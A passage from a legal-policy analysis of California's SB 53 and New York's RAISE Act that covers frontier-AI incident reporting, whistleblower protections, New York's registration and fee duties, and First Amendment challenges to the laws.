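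No incident report to either state is publicly known. KQED reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't establish that it filed a report under SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's first yearly summary may at least show whether the state has reviewed any incidents.

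On July 21, OpenAI publicly connected its agents to the attack. If the intrusion had been reportable, California's deadline, counted from that date, would have been August 5. New York's would have been 12 days earlier, on July 24, had its law been in force. OpenAI may have known of the connection before July 21, in which case both deadlines would have come sooner.

### Following a federal reporting rule instead

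SB 53 lets a developer satisfy California's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California.

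A developer must declare to the office that it intends to use this option. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates SB 53. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the office must cancel the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

New York has almost the same provision, except that the developer must send the state a copy of any incident report when it files with federal authorities. California officials might have to rely on the federal government to pass the information on.

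The option to designate a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own could help California and New York against claims that their laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal law, because a company could follow one federal procedure instead of three or four state ones. But each state "may" designate a federal rule and doesn't have to. Their choices are also limited, since the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local covered the issue in September 2026.

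The provision does little to answer a free-speech objection, since a company can object to compelled speech whether state or federal law requires it. It could also create a new dispute, because a developer that chose to follow a designated federal guidance document could face a state penalty for departing from it, even though federal guidance is often voluntary. The state would answer that the developer had chosen to follow the guidance and could return to California's ordinary procedure.

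### Proposals to widen the duty

Most published criticism of the duty is that it covers too little. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, and to give regulators much more detail. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a regulator would have wanted to know how OpenAI detected the breach, how quickly it responded and whether earlier incidents had given it warning. Ziosi also urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

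A wider duty wouldn't necessarily be more exposed to challenge. A rule requiring a report whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights would cover more events than the current law, but a developer could tell much more easily whether it applied. Most of the extra details Arnold and Llerena want are also facts about what the company did. Adding broad triggers, such as any "unexpected" behavior, would be riskier because they could produce many reports with little connection to catastrophe and make the duty harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

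## Whistleblower protections and reporting channels

Incident reports depend on a developer recognizing and admitting its own failures. SB 53's whistleblower rules let officials and senior managers also hear from the employees who work on the risks. The rules are in California's Labor Code, and employees can sue to enforce them. A company would find it very hard to get a court to strike these rules down, but it is more likely to face a private suit over them than over any other duty in the law.

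### Which employees and which reports

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term clearly includes staff who test models for catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it might also include anyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. Courts may have to settle the point, according to the paper.

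Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own safety framework, or that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A developer also may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents these disclosures.

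SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, which now includes a violation of SB 53. But the expert report behind the bill noted that conduct can be dangerous without violating any existing law, and the Senate floor analysis reproduces that passage.

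SB 53's new whistleblower protection omits contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. An employee who fears that a model could kill 40 people in one incident has no protection under SB 53 unless the developer has also broken the law. The statute lists only officials and people inside the company as recipients of reports, so an employee who went straight to a newspaper would be taking a considerable risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* nonetheless describes the law as covering employees who warn the public.

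### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report these concerns anonymously within the company. Under the requirements reproduced by FindLaw, the developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

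An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identified them. The law doesn't expressly bar a company from trying to identify who wrote a report.

An employee who sues must show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other employees from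 speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction.

An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees. The section doesn't list damages or set a deadline for suing, omissions that Tech Policy Press criticizes. But it lets employees combine its remedies with those in other California laws. The general statute carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which the Institute considers too small to deter a large developer. A lawsuit for lost pay and stock could cost the developer far more.

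The attorney general must also publish an anonymized yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, beginning January 1, 2027, according to ZwillGen.

### New York's general whistleblower law

Unlike SB 53, the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also notes. An earlier draft would have banned retaliation and set penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates no private right to sue but preserves employees' rights under other laws.

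The most important of those laws is section 740 of New York's Labor Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's practice violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens fewer than 50 people. Before the state widened the statute, workers had to show an actual violation that created such a danger, according to Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*.

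| | SB 53 | California's general statute | New York's general statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for critical-incident risk | All employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| Reports of dangers that break no law | Yes, if the danger results from a catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Duty to tell the employer first | None | None | Usually, before going to a public body |
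| Anonymous internal channel | Required of large frontier developers | Not required | Not required |

New York requires employees to tell a supervisor first, with exceptions including imminent danger and a reasonable expectation that the employer will destroy evidence. An employee can seek reinstatement, lost wages, attorney's fees and, for willful violations, punitive damages. But the court can order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the suit had no basis in law or fact.

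New York's older law therefore protects some AI workers better than California's new one. A contractor who tests models in Manhattan can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but a contractor in San Francisco would first have to persuade a court that he was really an employee.

### Why most of the rules regulate conduct

Firing, demoting or suing someone is conduct, even though a manager uses words to do it. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still regulate conduct rather than speech. A ban on retaliation works in much the same way. The developer can still tell its staff, the attorney general and the press that the whistleblower is wrong.

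The ban on gag policies restricts a company's power to silence other people, so it is an unpromising target for a free-speech claim.

The anonymous channel is mainly a procedural requirement. The developer must write monthly updates, but these are private accounts of its own investigation, and the state doesn't dictate their conclusions. If a court treated the updates as speech, California could cite the Ninth Circuit's *Uber* decision to argue that they are commercial speech.

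### The notice to employees

The notice to staff is the only message the state prescribes. A developer must give covered employees "clear notice" of their rights and responsibilities. It can do this by keeping a notice posted in the workplace and sending an equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending a yearly written notice that each covered employee acknowledges.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *UAW-Labor Employment & Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003) shows how judges might treat this duty. The challengers objected to an executive order that made government contractors post a notice of certain labor rights, including the right not to join a union. The court upheld the order, deciding mainly that federal labor law did not preempt it. It also observed that employers have only a limited right to stay silent when the government requires notices of workplace rights and risks.

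In *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB* (2013), the same court struck down a rule requiring employers to post a notice about union rights. The rule covered nearly 6 million employers, most of them small businesses (D.C. Circuit, 2013). The 11-by-17-inch poster listed workers' rights to unionize, bargain collectively and strike, or to choose not to, according to Paley Rothman's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down NLRB Poster Requirement*. Under the rule, the National Labor Relations Board could treat failure to display the poster as an unfair labor practice and as evidence of hostility to unions.

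That decision rested on section 8(c) of the National Labor Relations Act, which stops the board from treating an employer's noncoercive views as an unfair labor practice. The court rejected the board's argument that the poster was the government's speech rather than the employer's, according to Baker Donelson's *NLRB Poster Rule Torn Down by the DC Circuit* (2013). National Law Review's *National Labor Relation Board's NLRB Poster Rule Rejected DC Circuit Court* reports that the court also rejected the argument that a poster containing only nonideological facts could not be compelled speech.

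A developer could quote that reasoning against SB 53, but the argument would be weak. Section 8(c) doesn't govern a state's whistleblower notice. The poster also concerned unionization, on which employers often have strong views. The board wrote the poster's text, while SB 53 lets a developer write its own notice and add that it considers its models safe. The notice must explain what employees may report, but that doesn't imply there is anything to report.

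In *National Association of Manufacturers et al v. Perez et al* (2015), a later case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, manufacturers complained that a federal notice bearing the Labor Department's seal listed some union-related rights and omitted others. A developer that chooses its own words would have trouble making the same complaint.

The notice would probably pass *Zauderer* review or intermediate scrutiny, because it accurately describes legal rights that are part of the employment relationship. Under strict scrutiny, a developer would argue that California could advertise the law itself. The state could answer that only the developer knows which employees are covered. A judge might also hesitate to strike down the notice because the same objection would threaten many other workplace posters. White's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates NLRB Posting Rule* reports that the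 AFL-CIO gave a similar warning after the 2013 decision. If a court did strike down the notice, employees would keep all their other rights under the section.

### Confidentiality agreements and federal law

SB 53 limits confidentiality agreements only where they would prevent a protected disclosure. A developer can still enforce them against an employee who gives secrets to a journalist or competitor. In August 2025, xAI sued a former researcher whom it accused of taking Grok's trade secrets to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect someone who did this, because a rival company isn't a permitted recipient.

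The ban on enforcing gag clauses also applies to agreements that employees signed before 2026. A developer could challenge this under the Constitution's Contracts Clause, which limits a state's power to impair existing contracts. The challenge looks weak because the ban affects a small part of each agreement and has an obvious public purpose.

Trade-secret law raises a harder problem. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act immunizes people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that may be legal. An employee who revealed a secret safety test to the attorney general could therefore be protected from dismissal but less certainly from a federal trade-secret claim. The developer might argue that SB 53 conflicts with the federal act. A court could avoid the conflict by finding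 that a confidential report to a law enforcement official is not misappropriation. Even if the argument succeeded, it would affect only reports that contain trade secrets and allege no violation.

Overlap with other federal whistleblower laws is unlikely to invalidate SB 53's whistleblower protections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud, and it expressly preserves their rights under state law. Federal labor law displaces some state rules about union activity and collective action, but SB 53 is about public safety, and an employee can use its protections without acting together with coworkers.

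The overlap mostly means that developers can face more claims from the same dispute. Attaullah Baig, a former WhatsApp security executive, says Meta fired him after he reported concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission and filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). If an employee of a publicly traded AI developer believed the company was misleading investors about safety, the employee could have both federal and California claims.

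### An employee's claim from report to remedy

The Senate's floor analysis found that the bill didn't clearly specify who would enforce the whistleblower rules, although it projected costs for both the Department of Justice and the Labor Commissioner. That makes it hard for a developer to choose an official to sue before the rules are enforced against it. When an employee sues, the defendant is the employer, and the dispute is usually about why the employer acted. The company can contest that without raising the Constitution, so it could win every such case without affecting the statute's validity.

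Devin Kim's suit against xAI, filed in a California court on June 9, 2026, shows how a claim might develop. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that he warned managers in 2025 that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that he proposed stronger tests and safeguards. Kim says he moved full-time to the safety team in July and helped collect data on catastrophic risks there. He also says he found that Grok discriminated against some racial groups, and reported this to the legal department and to Musk.

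On September 12, Kim updated Musk on the project. Three days later, the company's co-founder Jimmy Ba fired Kim, who had planned to present his work that week. Kim says Ba kept changing the reason for firing him.

Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after that, so Kim sued under the general statute and other state laws. He must therefore show he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting violations of law. His lawyers connect his warnings to a federal weapons statute, consumer-protection law and a state policy against AI discrimination.

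If the same events had happened a year later, Kim could have added a claim under SB 53. He would probably have been a covered employee once he joined the safety team, but it is less clear whether he would have been covered in his earlier job leading research tools. His warnings about biological weapons could qualify for protection without any violation of law, especially if test results supported them. A general complaint that xAI neglected safety might not be specific enough. His findings about racial bias would still depend on the general statute, because bias is not a catastrophic risk.

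Ba and Musk had authority over Kim, so reports to them would count. Reports to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, would count only if he had authority over Kim or was a covered employee who could investigate the problem. The short time between the reports and the firing, along with Ba's shifting explanations, could show that the reports were a contributing factor. xAI would then need clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason, such as poor performance.

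Kim is seeking lost pay and benefits, including stock, damages for emotional distress, punitive damages, and legal fees. He doesn't ask for a temporary injunction in his complaint, although both SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law let an employee seek one and ask for the job back while the case continues.

xAI might have a serious constitutional defense against an order to rehire a whistleblower. In *McDermott v. Ampersand Publishing* (2010), the Ninth Circuit refused to make a newspaper temporarily rehire employees who had been fighting its owner over editorial control, because the order could have violated the paper's First Amendment rights. A developer could argue that it has a similar right to choose who shapes its chatbot's political answers. That argument would have some force if the dispute were about political bias, but much less if the employee had been testing whether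 the model could help make a weapon. Even if the argument succeeded, it would probably defeat only the rehiring order, not the employee's claim for money.

Other engineers have used the same general statutes. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued after the company fired him in September 2025, according to DigiconAsia. No suit under SB 53's own whistleblower section had become public by the end of November 2026, although private arbitration or a settlement could keep a claim confidential.

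## New York's additional duties and its courts

RAISE has no whistleblower section, but it imposes several duties on large frontier developers that SB 53 doesn't. They must register with a new state office, disclose their main owners and pay for their own oversight, and the office can add further rules. These provisions carry little free-speech risk as written. Both states also impose disclosure duties, and the larger difference there is in federal precedent, which is mostly more favorable to factual disclosure requirements in New York than in California.

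### Duties found only in RAISE

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, administers the act. Governor Hochul appointed the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The news site Infobae reports in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) that the registration portal opened on November 10.

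| Provision | What it adds | Begins | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement, § 1428(1)–(3) | Names, addresses, contacts and major owners | January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | Low |
| Assessment, § 1428(4) | A share of the cost of administering the act | January 1, 2027 | Low to moderate, depending on the formula |
| Schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, § 1422(2) | The office must agree to anything other than quarterly filing | January 1, 2027 | Low for the schedule itself |
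| Rulemaking, § 1429 | Possible new reporting or publication duties | January 1, 2027 | Low until the office adopts a rule |

California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule for the internal-use summaries by informing the state, while New York can refuse the alternative schedule. National Law Review notes that current guidance requires a developer to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30.

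### Registration and ownership

Registration is a condition of doing business. Section 1428, published as New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share.

A challenger could call this a prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires a speaker to get permission before speaking. Courts are hostile to licensing systems that let officials decide who may speak. The challenger would have to persuade a judge that operating a chatbot is speech by the developer, a question courts have not settled. Even then, section 1428 gives the office no power to reject a developer because of its model's output. The clause most open to challenge requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office",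 without limiting what the office may require. The office would invite a lawsuit if it used that clause to demand a company's views on AI risk, but not if it only asked for an address.

The ownership rules require more disclosure from private companies than from public ones. A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers must also renew the statement after any material change, so a private company that raises money often may have to file often.

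These are facts about the company, and federal securities law already requires people who acquire more than 5 percent of a public company's voting shares to identify themselves. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision protecting charities' donor lists is a weak precedent for an investor who wants to stay anonymous, because buying a large stake in a business is rarely a political act. Disclosure statements are less certain to stay secret than incident reports. RAISE exempts incident reports from the public-records law but doesn't mention disclosure statements, so a developer would have to rely on the general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

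The daily penalty of $1,000 comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with revenues above $500 million. The attorney general may have a stronger remedy, because she can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to transmit "a compliant document required to be published or transmitted", and a disclosure statement seems to be such a document. According to Infobae, state officials have not explained how they would treat a company that doesn't register.

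The penalty clause in Section 1428 also contains a drafting error, because it refers to a "large frontier model", which RAISE never defines. A court would probably read the term as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, so a vagueness defense based on this error would be unlikely to succeed.

### The fee

The department divides the costs of administering RAISE among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The statute doesn't specify whether that means equal shares or shares based on revenue, computing power or something else.

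New York's Department of Financial Services routinely charges the companies it regulates for their own supervision. It told the State Assembly in testimony that these assessments fund it entirely, with no money from the state's General Fund. But it regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, while only a handful of AI developers will split the cost of supervision under the RAISE Act.

Because the assessment falls on so few developers, a challenger's best free-speech precedent is *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink partly because it fell on only a few large newspapers. New York could answer with *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), which let a city charge for a parade license to cover its administrative and policing costs. *Cox* is the closer precedent as long as the assessment pays only for running the act. If the state used the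 money for general AI research, the developers would have a stronger case.

A formula based on worldwide revenue could also be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause, because a company might pay New York for business it does elsewhere. A formula based on the office's work on each developer would be safer.

A developer might have to make these arguments in state court, because the federal Tax Injunction Act stops federal judges from blocking most state taxes. In 2020 the Second Circuit relied on that law to reject a drug-industry suit over New York's opioid surcharge. But the RAISE assessment funds supervision of the companies that pay it, so it looks more like a regulatory fee, which the Tax Injunction Act doesn't cover.

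### Rules that don't exist yet

DIGIT can adopt rules to implement RAISE, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's text lists examples such as requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send their safety frameworks to the office. Requiring a developer to send the state a framework it has already published would add almost nothing to the existing burden on speech. Requiring a developer to publish its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would raise the same problem as California's climate-risk law.

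A challenge to a rule would be premature before DIGIT writes it, because a judge wouldn't know what speech it compels. After that, a developer could also claim under state law that DIGIT had made policy choices that belong to the legislature. New York's highest court struck down health officials' smoking rules on that ground in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). RAISE's list of examples would help DIGIT answer such a claim, although "may consider" is an odd way to grant power to impose duties. The claim would belong in state court, because federal judges generally can't order state officials to obey state law.

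The office could also create a constitutional problem without adopting a rule if it threatened enforcement against a company that wouldn't change the wording of its framework. Infobae reports that a new research center at Binghamton University will help the office review these frameworks. Commenting on them would be harmless. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that a former head of the same department had coerced insurers into cutting ties with the gun-rights group because of its advocacy. A developer could cite that case if officials used informal pressure to control what its framework said about AI risk.

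### How the Second Circuit treats factual disclosures

A federal suit against New York's attorney general or DIGIT would normally begin in a federal trial court in New York. Appeals would go to the Second Circuit, which isn't bound by the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

The Second and Ninth Circuits differ most on *Zauderer* review. In its climate and drug-price cases, the Ninth Circuit avoided deciding whether *Zauderer* applied and used intermediate scrutiny. The Second Circuit has applied *Zauderer* outside advertising for 25 years. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it upheld a Vermont law requiring lamps that contain mercury to carry labels disclosing the mercury and explaining how to dispose of the lamps. The court required only that the labels be reasonably related to Vermont's goal of reducing pollution, without proof that lamp makers were deceiving their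 customers.

The court took the same approach in 2009 when it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus. The restaurants objected that the rule made calories seem more important than other facts about food. The court thought the city could require one true fact without requiring all the others. A developer might similarly complain that a transparency report overemphasizes catastrophe, but this decision would make that complaint harder to sustain.

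The Second Circuit has also treated a required disclosure as "uncontroversial" even though its subject was bitterly disputed. In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), it applied lenient review to a New York law requiring employee handbooks to mention workers' rights over reproductive health decisions. An anti-abortion organization had objected to the notice, but the existence of those legal rights was not in dispute.

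Two older decisions limit this approach. *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows that might have received a synthetic growth hormone. The state had not claimed the milk was unsafe and relied on consumers' wish to know, which the court considered too weak an interest. New York should therefore defend RAISE as a safety law as well as a way to inform the public.

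*Safelite Group v. Jepsen* (2014) concerned a Connecticut law that required a company handling car-glass claims to name a competing repair shop if it recommended its own shop. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the required words were about another company, and found the law likely unconstitutional. A developer could cite *Safelite* if a risk summary mostly discusses what criminals might do, but the state would answer that the summary is still about the developer's own model.

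### The algorithmic pricing notice

The most recent of these precedents, which also involves software, concerns New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act. Under the act, businesses that use customers' personal data to set individual prices must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation sued, and Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed its case on October 8, 2025.

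Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* (2025) explains that Judge Rakoff applied *Zauderer* because he found the notice factual and uncontroversial. The federation relied on the Ninth Circuit's decision against cancer warnings for glyphosate, which were technically accurate but could have misled readers. Judge Rakoff distinguished that case because the federation had not alleged that the pricing notice used any word in a sense other than its ordinary one.

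He also rejected the argument that the notice made retailers take sides in a public debate. A fact isn't controversial just because a business would rather not disclose it. The retailers could stop using personalized prices, or keep using them and defend the practice in their own words. Clark Hill quotes the judge as finding "no more than a conclusory assertion" that AI and algorithms are controversial topics.

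A company challenging RAISE could do better on that last point by pleading specific disagreements among experts about AI catastrophe and quoting the California committee analysis that acknowledged them. The pricing notice is also far simpler than a risk summary. A retailer knows whether it used an algorithm, and the notice appears beside the price.

Because Judge Rakoff dismissed the complaint, New York didn't have to produce evidence that the pricing notice helps shoppers. California has won only the first ruling in its case with xAI and may still have to prove that training-data summaries are useful. If a judge treated RAISE's basic transparency report as Judge Rakoff treated the pricing notice, a challenge to it could be dismissed before New York had to produce evidence.

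The federation had until November 10, 2025, to appeal, and whether it did is unconfirmed. Judge Rakoff's opinion doesn't bind other judges, but a Second Circuit ruling on the notice would control a RAISE case.

### X's suit over content-moderation reports

Unlike the pricing case, X Corp.'s challenge to the Stop Hiding Hate Act raises the question of how far a state can go in requiring a separate report. The act, which Hochul signed in December 2024, requires social media companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue to report twice a year to the attorney general on how they moderate content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Penalties can reach $15,000 per violation per day.

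X sued in Manhattan in June 2025, arguing that New York copied the California reporting law that the Ninth Circuit had found likely unconstitutional in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, and that the state is pressuring platforms to remove lawful speech. X also argues that the bill's sponsors showed hostility to a viewpoint when they refused, in a letter, to discuss changes with the company because of Musk's record on content moderation.

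The suit's status in late 2026 is also unconfirmed, so it is safer to treat the case as an open question than as a precedent for either side. A win for New York would greatly strengthen the defense of RAISE, because a court that upheld mandatory reports on hate speech would have little reason to reject mandatory reports on cyberattacks. A win for X would do less damage, because the state could argue that RAISE requires developers to report on their own models and doesn't make them classify users' opinions. Developers would benefit most if the court held that reports submitted to the state or published separately from any sale are not commercial speech.

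### What survives of NetChoice's objection

Before Hochul signed RAISE, the trade group NetChoice argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that the bill compelled speech and created liability for "vague, unpredictable, and ill-defined misuses". It also objected that the bill punished developers for what criminals do with their products and added to a patchwork of state laws. NetChoice was criticizing the June 2025 bill, much of which the 2026 amendment replaced.

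The RAISE Act is still open to a compelled-speech objection, and the amendment strengthened that objection by requiring more disclosure. The earlier bill already required developers to publish their safety protocols. The final law requires them to publish the framework instead, and adds transparency reports and public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The amendment also removed restrictions on conduct, so a larger share of the Act now regulates speech.

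The vagueness objection is much weaker now that the ban on deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm is gone. That ban was the objection's best target because, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* pointed out, the bill didn't quantify how much risk was unreasonable. NetChoice could still attack the deception branch of the incident definition as vague, but that would threaten only one kind of incident report.

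The objection that RAISE punishes developers for other people's crimes is now weak too. The attorney general's penalties are for a developer's own failures, such as not publishing a document or not following its framework. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm.

New York reduced the patchwork problem by copying California's definitions, but the deadlines for incident reports still differ and only New York requires registration. MultiState suggests that limiting RAISE to models developed, deployed or operating in New York may help it withstand legal challenges, though the help is modest because any popular model operates there. A stronger defense to a Commerce Clause claim is that RAISE treats in-state and out-of-state companies the same.

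The trade groups' constitutional arguments still have influence in Albany. On November 20, 2026, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she said the bill might "present constitutional and pragmatic challenges" because it covered every system regardless of context, including artistic work. Groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. A challenger might quote her in a suit over RAISE, but a governor's veto message doesn't bind a court. RAISE also covers far fewer companies and doesn't dictate the words of a warning.

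Some of NetChoice's older objections could return. Senator Gounardes has proposed bills that would require annual independent audits and set state minimum standards for safety frameworks. Both bills were in committee in September, according to *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Minimum standards would weaken one of New York's best arguments, that each developer decides what its own framework says. A standard requiring a particular safeguard might be defensible because it would regulate conduct, but one requiring a company to adopt the state's view of which dangers are serious would be much harder to defend.

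### The same risk summary in San Francisco and New York

The invented risk summary discussed earlier contains a virology score, a judgment that the model falls below the developer's threshold for help with biological weapons, and an opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable. In this example, the developer sues California in San Francisco and New York in Manhattan, arguing in each case that it shouldn't have to publish any of this.

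Both judges would first ask whether the summary is commercial speech. California has the easier argument, because the Ninth Circuit has classified some reports that don't accompany a sale as commercial speech. The Second Circuit's main disclosure cases involve labels, menus, sales calls and employee handbooks. A Manhattan judge could decide that a report on a developer's website is too far removed from a transaction to qualify. New York would then face strict scrutiny and lose the benefit of the Second Circuit's more favorable precedents.

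That outcome seems less likely than the alternative, because a transparency report describes a product and is published when the developer releases that product. If both judges call the summary commercial, the cases differ as follows.

| Part of the summary | San Francisco | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Virology score | Probably survives intermediate scrutiny, with evidence that it is useful | Probably survives *Zauderer*, perhaps without a trial |
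| Judgment that the model is below the threshold | Uncertain, because the Oregon and climate rulings point in different directions | Somewhat better for the state, but still uncertain |
| Opinion that the risk is acceptable | Probably fails if the law requires it | Also likely to fail, though no binding Second Circuit ruling on similar reports settles the point |

The choice of court could matter most for the threshold judgment. In San Francisco, the developer would quote the climate ruling's objection to speculative and contested judgments. The Manhattan judge could regard the sentence as a factual account of a decision the company has made, and reason that the developer can still add that it considers the whole subject overblown. But *Zauderer* covers only "purely factual" information, and a forecast of what a terrorist could do with a model is not a fact, even if the developer wrote it.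 If the judge took that view, New York would need to satisfy intermediate scrutiny, much as California would.

The difference between the two courts could soon narrow. If the Ninth Circuit panel in the xAI case applies *Zauderer* to training-data summaries, a San Francisco judge would have more reason to apply it to the test score.

Winning in only one court would do little to help the developer keep its summary private. An injunction against California's attorney general wouldn't stop New York's from enforcing RAISE, and a summary posted to comply with New York's law is public everywhere. The developer would have to win in both courts, or win at the Supreme Court after the two circuits disagree.

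## The Justice Department's stance on state AI disclosure laws

President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. By the end of November 2026, the department had joined one company's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination, but there were no reports of a federal suit over SB 53 or RAISE. The department would have trouble bringing one because it has no clear right to sue over a company's free speech, and Congress has passed no law that preempts either act.

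### The executive order and what came of it

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he complained that state AI laws form a patchwork of 50 regulatory systems, that some push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The only statute he singled out was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

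In his order, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a review of state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones and any that the Justice Department should consider challenging. At a minimum, Commerce had to list laws that may make developers "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". SB 53 and RAISE are obvious candidates, but Trump did not claim in the order that disclosure laws are generally unconstitutional. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would displace conflicting state laws.

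| Step in the order | Due | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce review of state AI laws | March 11 | Unpublished in late June, with no confirmed release since |
| Commerce notice denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | March 11 | Unpublished in late June; states still had no guidance on that money on September 30 |
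| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter truthful AI output | March 11 | Proposed on July 1, with no final version confirmed |
| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's review | No confirmed start |
| Recommended legislation | No deadline | Framework released March 20 |

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in a short memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). She repeated the order's three grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". She did not mention the First Amendment, although the last ground is broad enough to include it. The task force has members from the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme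 Court, so that office is involved in both this campaign and the government's position on compelled speech.

Lawyers expected Commerce's review to show which laws the Justice Department would challenge first. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) listed SB 53, RAISE and California's training-data law among those the review might name. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce on February 19 to include RAISE and Colorado's act, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. They wrote in their letter, posted by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, that Trump had told Commerce to consider whether state laws were consistent with the First Amendment.

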